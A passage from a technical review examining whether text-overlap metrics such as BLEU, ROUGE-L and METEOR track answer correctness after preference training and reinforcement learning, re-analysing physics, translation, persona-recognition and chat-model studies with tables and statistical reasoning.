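The gap shrank considerably on MATH-500, the comparison set, as well as on the problems the model had already seen, where Lin and colleagues emphasise that it nearly vanished. On both sets, most of the decline came during SFT. Reinforcement learning reduced the gap by 5.15 on the familiar problems and by 2.64 on the others, so familiarity can explain some of the decline, but less than one would infer from the final row. The model trained on mathematics also did better on tests from outside its training data, rising from 39.6 to 42.4 per cent on TheoremQA, for example. The training therefore did more than strengthen its memory of particular answers.

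This experiment shows that correctness can rise while the quality of the reasoning falls. The experimenters deliberately planted the memory of the answers, and they didn't compare the model's text with reference solutions. It is an inference that training would strengthen the recall of whole solutions in the same way and so raise overlap. This effect seems most likely for well-known problems whose solutions appear on many websites.

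### When overlap falls or hardly moves

The covariance result gives no reason to expect overlap to rise rather than fall. If labellers prefer answers that look unlike the references, overlap falls, and in the last row of the coin-flip table it does so while correctness improves by 23 points. In early work on summarisation from human feedback, people preferred summaries from a model trained on human preferences to those from a supervised model trained to imitate the reference summaries, even though the preference-trained model had somewhat lower ROUGE scores. The same could happen with worked solutions if the references are terse and labellers want each step explained.

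DPO can lower overlap in a less obvious way, called likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answers become less likely during training. Zhao and colleagues list this among the common problems in preference training. Suppose the log-probability of a preferred solution falls from −50 to −55, while that of the rejected one falls from −52 to −70. With β = 0.1, the wider gap cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.24, which looks like successful learning, but the preferred solution has become about 150 times less likely.

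When both answers in a pair become less probable, other answers must become more probable, and the pair doesn't determine which ones. If the preferred solutions were the reference solutions, the model is now less likely to reproduce them exactly. Overlap may still rise if the model has moved towards their general style, because the metrics score what the model writes, and an answer can share many phrases with a reference without matching it in full. Training on reference solutions with DPO therefore won't necessarily raise overlap, even though the first step of the argument about house style suggests it will.

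Some displacement can occur even at the exact optimum. An answer becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z_\lambda$, a kind of average reward over everything the model might write, and the better of two poor solutions can fall below that value.

With RLVR, the covariance formula gives a reason to expect only a small change in overlap. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

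$$\text{Cov}(M, C) = p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[M \mid C = 1] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid C = 0]\big)$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers. At first, overlap rises only to the extent that the model's correct answers already scored higher than its wrong ones. On problems where a metric barely separates the two, a large gain in correctness will leave little trace in the score. The opposite extreme is to use overlap itself as the reward, in which case the covariance becomes the variance of *M* and overlap can't go down.

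Some evidence suggests that RLVR achieves its gains with small parameter changes. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared models' parameters before and after training. The changes from SFT, and from training on a stronger model's outputs, were ten to a hundred times larger than those from reinforcement learning. When they kept only the largest component of each reinforcement learning change and scaled it up to the size of the full change, the models retained on average about 99 per cent of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. This did not hold for SFT.

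Cai and colleagues also report that changing a small number of tokens in the reasoning was enough to reach performance comparable to the fully trained model's. If correctness depends on a few tokens, a metric that weights every token equally will mostly miss the improvement. But small changes in parameters or in a few tokens don't guarantee similar texts. One different word near the start of a solution can lead the model to use another method, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. Overlap could then rise or fall a lot, depending on whether the reference solution uses that method.

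## When studies report both overlap and correctness, do they agree?

Preference training could raise overlap and correctness together, raise only one, or move them in opposite directions. Only studies that measure both can show which of these happens.

### A physics study with both measurements

In *Enhancing LLMs for Physics Problem-Solving using Reinforcement Learning with Human-AI Feedback*, Anand, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained five open models on high-school physics problems. They conclude that preference training considerably improved their best model's reasoning, citing its accuracy and high overlap scores. The models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so their accuracy means little today, but the relation between accuracy and overlap is still informative.

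The problems come from PhyQA, a set of about 9,500 questions with step-by-step solutions. It starts with a fixed number of problems per topic from Indian textbooks and adds variants made by paraphrase and by substitution, which evidently means changing the numbers in a problem.

Anand and colleagues picked 70 per cent of the problems at random for training, and don't mention keeping versions of the same problem together. If each textbook problem had five versions, the chance that none of the other four versions of a test problem was in the training data would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. A model could therefore do well on the test by recalling a solution and putting in new numbers. Also, 70 per cent of 9,500 is 6,650, but the preference data cover 8,100 questions, so they probably include some that were meant for testing.

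For each of these 8,100 questions, Anand and colleagues collected the reference solution and five other answers, one each from LLaMA2, WizardMath, Mistral, MAmmoTH and Google's Gemini. GPT-4 ranked the six by the quality of their reasoning after seeing examples that a person had ranked, and a diagram in the paper notes that humans validated the ranks. The researchers then paired the best answer with the worst, the second with the fifth and the third with the fourth, which gave 24,300 pairs. The reference solution is in a third of these pairs, but they don't report how often it was the preferred answer.

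One of the examples for GPT-4 suggests that correctness had little effect on the human's ranking. The question asks for the energy associated with a mass of 252.5 grams, which is 2.27 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E* = *mc*². Two of the four answers give this value. The other two give 2.27 × 10¹⁴ and 1.92 × 10¹⁰, and the human ranked both above the correct ones. The written explanation praises the wrong answers for discussing different types of energy and never mentions that their results are wrong. This is a single example, but labels like these would reward presentation more than correctness.

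The researchers first trained all five models with SFT on PhyQA solutions, then trained separate versions with PPO, DPO and ReMax, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs less compute than PPO. PPO and ReMax used rewards from a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the pairs. The researchers computed overlap for all five models but counted correct answers for only two, LLaMA2 and Mistral, on 100 randomly chosen problems. They don't say whether these problems came from held-out data.

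| Change | METEOR | BLEU-4 | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SFT to PPO | 25.53 → 58.67 | 2.74 → 32.81 | 21 → 38 |
| Mistral, SFT to DPO | 25.53 → 29.94 | 2.74 → 4.15 | 21 → 22 |
| LLaMA2, SFT to PPO | 28.09 → 39.32 | 2.97 → 5.33 | 9 → 18 |
| LLaMA2, SFT to DPO | 28.09 → 35.64 | 2.97 → 7.49 | 9 → 10 |

METEOR and correctness both rose in all four comparisons. They also gave the same ranking of the three versions of each model, with SFT lowest, then DPO, then PPO. If METEOR were unrelated to correctness, its ranking would match for both models one time in 36. This is real but limited evidence that overlap can indicate which training method worked best on a given model.

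The sizes of the gains agree much less well. DPO raised LLaMA2's METEOR score by more than a quarter but added only one correct answer out of 100. The 95 per cent interval for that change runs from about −7 to +9 points, so we can't tell whether DPO helped, did nothing or did harm. Even for the doubling under PPO, the interval just includes zero. Mistral's gain of 17 points under PPO, with an interval of about 5 to 29, is the only one of the four that is clearly more than chance. These intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent. The models apparently answered the same problems, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but that needs per-problem results, which the researchers did not publish.

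More correct answers can't account for the whole rise in Mistral's METEOR score. If every correct answer scored 100 and every wrong one 0, both before and after training, 17 more correct answers in a hundred would add 17 points, but METEOR rose by 33. Even the top of the interval for the increase in correct answers, 29 points, is below 33. So some of the rise must come from answers that moved closer to the reference text without changing from wrong to right.

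Overlap does less well in comparisons between the two families. Anand and colleagues report both measures for eight models, the six above and two that used a prompting method called Recall. They also report 40 correct answers for GPT-3.5 and 72 for GPT-4, but no overlap scores for either.

| Model | METEOR | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, PPO | 58.67 | 38 |
| LLaMA2, PPO | 39.32 | 18 |
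| LLaMA2, DPO | 35.64 | 10 |
| Mistral, DPO | 29.94 | 22 |
| LLaMA2, SFT | 28.09 | 9 |
| Mistral, SFT | 25.53 | 21 |
| LLaMA2, Recall | 23.82 | 14 |
| Mistral, Recall | 20.19 | 16 |

Spearman's rank correlation between METEOR score and correct answers is 0.38, and it drops to 0.07 without the top model. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Both measures rank the four Mistral models in the same order. Among the four LLaMA2 models the correlation is 0.4, because the Recall version has the lowest METEOR score but more correct answers than SFT or DPO. The worst errors come from comparing models from different families. LLaMA2 with DPO scores ten points higher on METEOR than Mistral with SFT but solves fewer than half as many problems.

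The result also depends on the metric. Across the same eight models, the correlation with correct answers is 0.50 for BERTScore, 0.38 for ROUGE-L and 0.17 for BLEU-4. BLEU-4 ranks LLaMA2's DPO version above its PPO version, although the PPO version solved 18 problems and the DPO version solved 10. BLEU-1, which counts only single words, fell from 8.37 to 7.10 when PPO doubled LLaMA2's correct answers.

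### Why did Mistral's overlap rise so much?

A change of style is the obvious explanation, but the SFT results are hard to reconcile with it. SFT on the dataset's own solutions should have brought the answers closer to the reference style, yet METEOR fell below the untrained model's score in all five families, for example from 36.65 to 28.09 for LLaMA2 and from 28.59 to 25.53 for Mistral. LLaMA2's gain from DPO only partly reversed this drop, leaving its final score a point below the untrained model's. Anand and colleagues don't report accuracy for the untrained models, so we can't tell whether SFT also made the answers worse.

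Answer length may be part of the explanation. After SFT, Mistral scored 25.53 on METEOR but only 6.58 on BLEU-1. METEOR favours recall and BLEU favours precision, so this gap suggests answers that covered a fair amount of the reference but added a lot of other text, as happens when a model doesn't stop after its solution. BLEU-1 rose to 40.04 after PPO, which would fit a model that had learned to stop. This is a guess, since the paper reports no answer lengths.

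The scores also suggest that PPO led the models to reproduce long stretches of the reference text. ROUGE-1 counts single words shared with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Mistral's ROUGE-2 score was half its ROUGE-1 score both before and after SFT. After PPO, its ROUGE-2 was 51.55 and its ROUGE-1 was 57.94, a ratio of 0.89, so the words that matched the reference nearly always had matching neighbours. LLaMA2's ratio rose from 0.47 to 0.78 under PPO. DPO left the ratio near one half in both model families.

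We would expect this pattern from a model that recalls the solution to a sibling problem and changes the numbers. Its overlap would rise on nearly every problem, and it would gain correct answers wherever it got the new arithmetic right. The errors fit this explanation, since 35 of Mistral's 62 wrong answers after PPO were computation errors, which often reduce overlap only slightly. If the explanation is right, the 17 extra correct answers are real, but the improvement may not carry over to problems without a sibling in the training data.

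It is harder to say whether the reasoning improved. Anand and colleagues remark that "correct answers for the wrong reasons" occurred 10 per cent of the time, but their table of errors has no category for such answers. It lists the 35 computation errors, 10 errors in working out what the problem asks, 9 conceptual errors, 8 errors in turning concepts into equations, and 38 "perfect" answers, which add up to 100. Either the remark refers to the ten misread problems, or ten of the 38 "perfect" answers weren't perfect and only 28 had both a correct answer and sound reasoning.

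Their published example shows that this can happen. The problem is to find the acceleration of a particle whose position is 8*t*² **i** + 3 **j** − 17*t*² **k**. The PPO model correctly answers 16 **i** − 34 **k**. It then suggests using the chain rule, which has no role here, garbles the rule, and repeats the answer without working out the velocity.

The study's other measure of reasoning can't show whether training improved reasoning, because the score is reported only for the PPO model. Human graders gave that model's solutions an average of 0.74 out of 1 across six skills, such as identifying assumptions and explaining why a formula applies. Correct arithmetic counts for only 0.15 of the total, so a wrong answer can still score well.

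A later physics study with a shared author, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, measured final answers directly and also found little gain from DPO. They trained four small models on 2,494 problems. Their preferred solutions were verified as correct, and their rejected ones contained deliberately inserted errors, so the pairs had a much clearer link to correctness than GPT-4's rankings. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was still almost the same after DPO as after SFT:

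| Model | Prompting only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1 | 41.0 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 32.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 44.8 | 44.0 | 44.1 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 50.5 | 51.0 | 52.1 |

Jaiswal and colleagues used a different dataset and trained with DPO for only one pass through the data. Even so, their results make it more plausible that DPO had little or no effect in the earlier study, where each DPO comparison showed a single extra correct answer.

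### When overlap covers only part of the test

In *Omni-Persona* (Lee et al., 2026), overlap and correctness agreed on the questions that the overlap metric covered, but the model did no better on the test as a whole. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a person and answer a question about them. The model receives a photograph, a voice recording or a description, along with profiles of four people. In 391 of the 750 items, one of the profiles belongs to the right person. In the other 359, none does, and the model should say that it can't tell.

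The researchers trained four models with RLVR. They used rules to check whether the model had matched a face or voice correctly, and an LLM judge to check its answers to text questions. Correctly declining to answer earned the same reward as a correct answer. In the table, "calibrated accuracy" is the share of all 750 items handled correctly. A different LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answerable items, and a search for set phrases identified refusals.

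| Model | ROUGE-L | Correct on answerable items (%) | Correct refusals on the rest (%) | Calibrated accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 35.6 → 44.8 | 34.0 → 40.9 | 39.6 → 26.7 | 36.7 → 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 45.4 → 55.4 | 38.6 → 47.8 | 22.6 → 7.2 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 52.9 → 54.9 | 41.7 → 44.5 | 21.7 → 10.3 | 32.1 → 28.1 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 56.5 → 58.4 | 46.8 → 48.6 | 14.2 → 10.6 | 31.2 → 30.4 |

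ROUGE-L rose by 9.2 and 10.0 points on the Qwen models, but calibrated accuracy fell by about 2.5 points on both. This is possible because Oh and colleagues computed ROUGE-L only on the 391 answerable items, according to an appendix. The judge also found a clear improvement on those items. The smaller Qwen model got about 27 more of them right, but it gave about 46 fewer correct refusals on the remaining items. The gains on answerable items and the losses of correct refusals are statistically significant for both Qwen models, but the falls in calibrated accuracy are not. The safest reading is therefore that training made these models more willing to answer without making them better overall.

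The drop in refusals probably also produced much of the rise in overlap. A refusal shares almost no text with a reference answer, and the larger Qwen model went from attempting 82 per cent of the answerable items to 98 per cent. If refusals score close to zero, the extra attempts alone account for nearly nine of the larger model's ten extra ROUGE-L points, and for about half of the smaller model's gain. Accuracy among attempted answers rose only from 47 to 49 per cent on the larger model and from 45 to 48 per cent on the smaller one.

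On answerable items, though, ROUGE-L was a good guide to the effect of training. Oh and colleagues also made two SFT versions of each model, one with 1,000 examples and one with 10,000. Across all twelve trained versions, ROUGE-L and the judge never moved in opposite directions. Three of the SFT versions have exactly the same automatic scores and average answer length as the untrained model, yet the judge's figure differs by 0.5 to 1 point. The outputs were probably the same, in which case these differences roughly show the judge's noise.

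ROUGE-L also correlated somewhat better with the judge's scores after reinforcement learning. Their correlation across individual answers averaged 0.70 for the RLVR models, 0.63 for the untrained models and 0.62 for the SFT models. These were short answers about one fact, such as a person's job, so a correct answer had fewer ways to differ from the reference than in the statistics and medical studies.

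Comparisons between unrelated models were again less reliable. MiniCPM-o 4.5 had the highest ROUGE-L score, 67.6, but got only 41.7 per cent of answerable items right. Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 62.1 and got 60.1 per cent right. MiniCPM's answers averaged 716 words and Gemini's 36, and the benchmark's version of ROUGE-L measures only recall, so extra words don't lower the score. MiniCPM came last on token F1, which also counts precision.

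A developer who compares training methods by overlap could therefore choose the wrong one. When Oh and colleagues removed the reward for locating the right profile, the smaller Qwen model's calibrated accuracy rose to 45.7 per cent, the highest of any version they tested. But it got only 31.5 per cent of answerable items right, fewer than before training. They don't report ROUGE-L for this version, but it very likely fell, because the model also attempted fewer answerable items. The same could happen with worked problems if some lack the information needed for a solution, since a benchmark with a reference solution for every problem doesn't test whether a model notices that information is missing.

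### Translation

Translation should suit overlap metrics better than physics does, because the source text fixes most of what a good translation must contain. Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026) trained Gemma2-9B on preference pairs to translate between English and six Romance languages, and their results in *CLewR* allow a fairly direct test of this. They used DPO and two related methods: CPO, which drops DPO's comparison with the starting model, and ARPO, which pushes less hard against a rejected translation that is close to the preferred one. They ran each method with and without a curriculum that presents the pairs from easy to hard and restarts with each pass through the data.

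The table shows what the curriculum changed. The judge, GPT-5.1, scored translations for accuracy and fluency. Versions 1 and 2 are the researchers' own variants of ARPO.

| Method | BLEU, from English | Judge, from English | BLEU, into English | Judge, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.26 → 22.35 | 84.30 → 83.71 | 33.17 → 31.86 | 92.59 → 92.49 |
| CPO | 33.53 → 36.24 | 85.40 → 87.99 | 36.44 → 40.33 | 92.08 → 93.99 |
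| ARPO | 35.37 → 36.63 | 88.84 → 88.54 | 37.68 → 40.44 | 94.15 → 94.42 |
| ARPO, version 1 | 36.35 → 37.45 | 90.23 → 90.00 | 40.32 → 41.28 | 94.76 → 95.14 |
| ARPO, version 2 | 36.46 → 37.45 | 90.41 → 90.04 | 40.10 → 41.09 | 94.80 → 95.21 |

BLEU and the judge moved in the same direction in seven of the ten comparisons. Across the ten trained models, the rank correlation between BLEU and the judge's scores was about 0.75 for translation from English and 0.81 for translation into English, far higher than METEOR's correlation with correct physics answers. Large BLEU differences were especially reliable. CPO's gains of three to four BLEU points came with clear gains in the judge's scores.

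All three disagreements occur in translation from English with ARPO, where the curriculum added 1.0 to 1.3 BLEU points but the judge's score fell by 0.2 to 0.4. Repeated runs differed by only a few hundredths of a point, so training noise doesn't explain the BLEU gains. Dragomir and colleagues don't give an uncertainty for the judge's scores, so the small declines may be noise. But COMET, a metric trained to predict human ratings of translations, also showed no improvement in these three cases. A gain of about one BLEU point, even a statistically significant one, was therefore not enough to show that the translations had improved.

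These comparisons are between training methods, and the judge did not score the untrained model. That model was scored with COMET, however. For translation into English, DPO lowered BLEU from 34.98 to an average of 33.17 but raised COMET from 85.57 to 87.77. The runs varied enough that the fall in BLEU could be chance, but someone who looked only at BLEU would still have missed the clear improvement in COMET.

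In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) report another case in which overlap barely changed. They used DPO to improve a 9-billion-parameter model's translations from English into Slovene. Average BLEU rose from 0.277 to 0.281 on a public benchmark of single sentences, but on unseen articles the share of outputs that were in the wrong language or cut short fell from 13 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

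The two results come from different tests, so BLEU didn't necessarily fail to detect the improvement. Vajda and colleagues point out that these failures were rarer on short texts, which left little for the benchmark to detect. They also report higher COMET scores on the articles that had no such failures, but they had used a version of COMET to choose more than half of the training pairs, so those scores aren't independent evidence. The fall in failures is better evidence, even though they used the same checks to build some of the pairs, because a translation into the wrong language is a failure regardless of who counts it.

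In *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, small differences in overlap matched the verdicts of two independent judges. *PEGRL* trained models to translate a text and then correct their own draft, and compared them with models trained only to translate. Overlap was part of the reward for both, so this isn't preference training. The judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each compared 998 pairs of translations in each language direction. The table leaves out ties and invalid verdicts. The overlap metric is BLEU for the two directions with Chinese. For Finnish and Turkish, it is chrF++, which compares sequences of characters and words.

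| Direction | Lead in overlap | Preferred by Gemini | Preferred by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Finnish | 1.57 | 64% | 63% |
| English to Turkish | 0.94 | 61% | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 1.00 | 56% | 55% |
| Chinese to English | 0.29 | 50% | 52% |

The new method led on overlap in all four directions, and neither judge preferred the older one in any of them. Where the overlap lead was smallest, the judging was also nearly tied. Both methods were trained with the same overlap metric in their reward, which may help explain the agreement, since training gave neither a special incentive to gain overlap at the expense of quality.

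### Gains on a task that wasn't trained

If overlap can rise through a general change in how a model writes, training on one task might raise overlap on another. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) report such a result in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*. They wanted a model whose text was easy for a detector to identify as machine-written, without making its answers worse. For each prompt, they sampled five answers, scored them on task performance and on how confidently the detector identified them as machine-written, and used the best and worst as a pair for DPO.

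For essays, the task score was an LLM judge's rating on a nine-point scale. Training on essays raised that score from 6.77 to 7.19. It also raised ROUGE-L on long answers to general questions from 22.9 to 24.2, a statistically significant gain, although the training used neither such questions nor ROUGE-L. For the question-answering task, the researchers used ROUGE-L as the task score. Training on that task raised ROUGE-L more, to 25.8, but the judge's score for essays fell to 6.64, a change the researchers don't mark as significant.

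Saito and colleagues scored each task in only one way, so the essay-trained model may also have answered the questions better. But the detector recognised both its essays and its answers more easily after training, so its writing style had changed on the untrained task too.

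## Can training directly on overlap make a model better?

When Saito and colleagues trained a model on answers they had chosen by ROUGE-L, its ROUGE-L score rose. This was expected, since the covariance result implies that training on a score tends to raise it. It's less obvious whether training on overlap also improves answers by other measures.

### BLEU as a reward for chat models

The best evidence that training on overlap can make a model better comes from *BLEUBERI*, which used BLEU instead of a reward model. Chang and colleagues first checked how often BLEU agrees with people. They took 889 conversations, leaving out ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. They then had several large language models write reference answers.

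| Way of picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6 per cent for the larger reward model. With either figure, BLEU came close to both reward models and did much better than length alone. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. Like the reference, the preferred answer had a heading for each language and the figure of 6.1 billion, so BLEU rewarded both its format and a correct fact.

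The result depends heavily on which model writes the references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72 per cent. With one from a very small Qwen model, it was 60.9 per cent, worse than always picking the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references gave only 69.5 per cent, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, agreement fell as the difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78.

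Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, they chose the 5,000 on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. The references came with the dataset, and people had written a little under half of those in the pool. For comparison, the researchers trained models with SFT on the same references, and with GRPO using either the smaller reward model or random numbers as rewards. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the models on four chat benchmarks. The table gives the averages.

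| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, a first round of SFT) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains from training on BLEU came from the reward and not just from more training. Training on BLEU nearly matched training on the reward model for the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it for Llama. But SFT did as well as BLEU or better when run for the same number of steps. The useful information was evidently in the reference texts, and rewarding outputs for resembling them had no clear advantage over training the model to copy them.

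In further tests on 1,000 prompts, the results depended heavily on the choice of prompts and references. The larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on random ones, and 33.4 after training on the easiest, which is below its untrained score. Replacing the dataset's references with Gemini's lowered the average from 45.3 to 34.6, eliminating almost all of the gain from training.

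The factuality test used VeriScore, software that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. On three sets of questions, the model trained on BLEU had the highest share of supported claims. On FreshQA, for example, its share was 63.9 per cent, against 56.0 for the model trained with the reward model and 57.2 for SFT. VeriScore's combined measure also considers how many supported claims an answer makes. On that measure, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the reward-model version on two of the sets and matched it on FreshQA.

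VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question, and its verdicts can be inconsistent. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, and each gave a different wrong birth date. VeriScore accepted the BLEU-trained model's claim that Tanaka was the oldest living person but rejected its claim that Tanaka was still alive. It also accepted the irrelevant claim that Tanaka had lived through the First World War.

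Two co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the larger Qwen model. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs, and the other in 52.5 per cent. Both figures count ties in BLEU's favour. At least one annotator called a tie in 57 pairs, so the BLEU-trained model won at most 87 of the 240 judgements and lost 96. The two models were therefore about equally good, with the BLEU-trained one perhaps slightly behind, as on the benchmarks. When both annotators had a preference, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.34).

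### Tests by other teams

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with other prompts and with references written by GPT-4o-mini. It averaged scores across five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, most of which rely on an LLM judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| GRPO, random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 31.6 | 23.8 |
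| SFT, one copy of the same prompts | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| GRPO, reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 |

BLEU again produced a large gain that random rewards did not, but here it was well behind the reward model and also behind SFT. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have put less effort into tuning BLEU, but they had no obvious reason to favour SFT.

Their own reward uses less of the reference's wording. A language model extracts the main points of the reference and a few keywords for each, about 15 per cent of the text. The content reward scores each point by dividing the length of the longest common subsequence of keywords by the length of the longer keyword list, then averages the scores. Small programs check length and format separately. Training with this reward reached 39.8 on the larger model and 31.1 on the smaller one, the best results in the comparison. Matching much of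 the text that BLEU rewards therefore seems unnecessary and may even do harm.

*BLEUBERI* also did poorly in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), which tested the released models. The 2025 paper's own Llama model, trained with a reward model, outscored the *BLEUBERI* version by about 13 points on open-ended benchmarks. That model also learned to reason before answering, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

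### Does it help with mathematics?

None of this shows that training on BLEU improves reasoning. Chang and colleagues list mathematics among their method's weak areas, because BLEU agreed poorly with users there. When they made the model write out its reasoning before answering, its chat average fell from 45.3 to 38.6, though they also changed the batch size and the length limit.

Jiang and colleagues did test mathematics. Their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, measure correct answers:

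| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 54.0 |
| GRPO, random reward | 68.3 | 59.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 68.0 | 59.9 |
| GRPO, reward model | 68.8 | 59.6 |

The smaller model's mathematics score rose by nearly six points when it was trained on BLEU. It rose as much when random numbers replaced BLEU, so the gain can't have come from what BLEU measures.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews a case in which random rewards produced an even larger gain, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the clipping in GRPO strengthens a habit the model already has, such as reasoning in the form of code. Another is that the test was in the model's training data, since the model could complete 54.6 per cent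 of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each. A third is the strength of the starting model. Researchers haven't settled which explanation is right, but studies reporting gains on Qwen models clearly need a random-reward control.

### Embedding similarity as a reward

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, BERTScore, an embedding-based reward, did no better than BLEU. With five references, training on either one gave an average of 44.2.

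BERTScore failed as a reward in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), where the task was to reconstruct a text from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. The researchers paired the reconstructions with the highest and lowest BERTScore against the original and trained on the pairs with DPO. BERTScore hardly changed, and the model preserved slightly less of the gist and detail. Training on an LLM judge's ratings of gist or detail improved both, even though BERTScore fell. This gain may be overstated because the ratings used in training were closely related to the test scores.

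### Rewards based on the likelihood of the final answer

Other researchers use the reference in a way that leaves the wording of the reasoning free. The model first writes its reasoning *z* for a question *x*. The training program then puts the reference's final answer $a^*$ in place of the model's own and computes how likely it is under the model. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm of this likelihood as a reward alongside an ordinary answer checker:

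$$r = \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z) = \sum_t \log \pi(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$$

A solution that uses an unusual method can get as much reward as one that follows the reference, if it makes the right answer just as likely. The reward doesn't compare the model's text with a reference solution, so it isn't an overlap metric.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the likelihood of the reference answer as the reward. If the model would give that answer 30 per cent of the time after a particular piece of reasoning, the reward is 0.3. Gupta and Joshi point out that this equals the average reward from exact matching when there is only one correct answer.

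The likelihood can drop sharply if the model would have chosen a synonym for even one word. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Their product is 0.008, and its cube root, which corrects for length, is 0.20. *RLPR* (2025) therefore averages the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.60. According to Gupta and Joshi, this reward had an AUROC of about 0.90 against human labels on general questions, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one. They also say that such rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

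Long answers cause a different problem, because their likelihoods can be too small to guide training. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the likelihood of the whole answer is about 2 in 10 billion, but its logarithm is about −22, which is still usable. This fits the finding of *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the log-likelihood was the only likelihood-based reward to work well in all its tests. On mathematics, it led to success rates as good as or better than those from ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The reference does help the model reach correct answers here, but the reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid.

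Ordinary overlap can also be useful when the output is short and has few correct forms. *STAR* (2026) trains small models to call software functions. Exact matching gives no credit to a call that differs from the reference only in capitalization or in leaving out an optional argument. *STAR* compares arguments by ROUGE-L, so the call with different capitalization gets full credit and the one missing an argument gets half.

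### Earlier work on translation and summaries

Researchers had trained models on overlap long before *BLEUBERI*, with mixed results. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes models trained first on human translations and then by reinforcement learning on a score based on BLEU. The reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16 for English to French. But human raters scored the translations 4.46 before it and 4.44 after, on a scale from 0 to 6. The paper suggests that the 500 sentences rated may have been too few, that the BLEU gain may have been too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

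*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) found a stronger effect on summaries. It compared three models, one trained to imitate reference summaries, one trained by reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L, and one trained on a mixture of both objectives. People rated 100 summaries from each model on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
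| Imitation | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L often ended its summaries in fragments. One, about a motor race, contains "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. Training partly on overlap did help, since the mixture improved both ROUGE-L and the human ratings, but someone choosing by ROUGE-L would have picked the worst of the three models.

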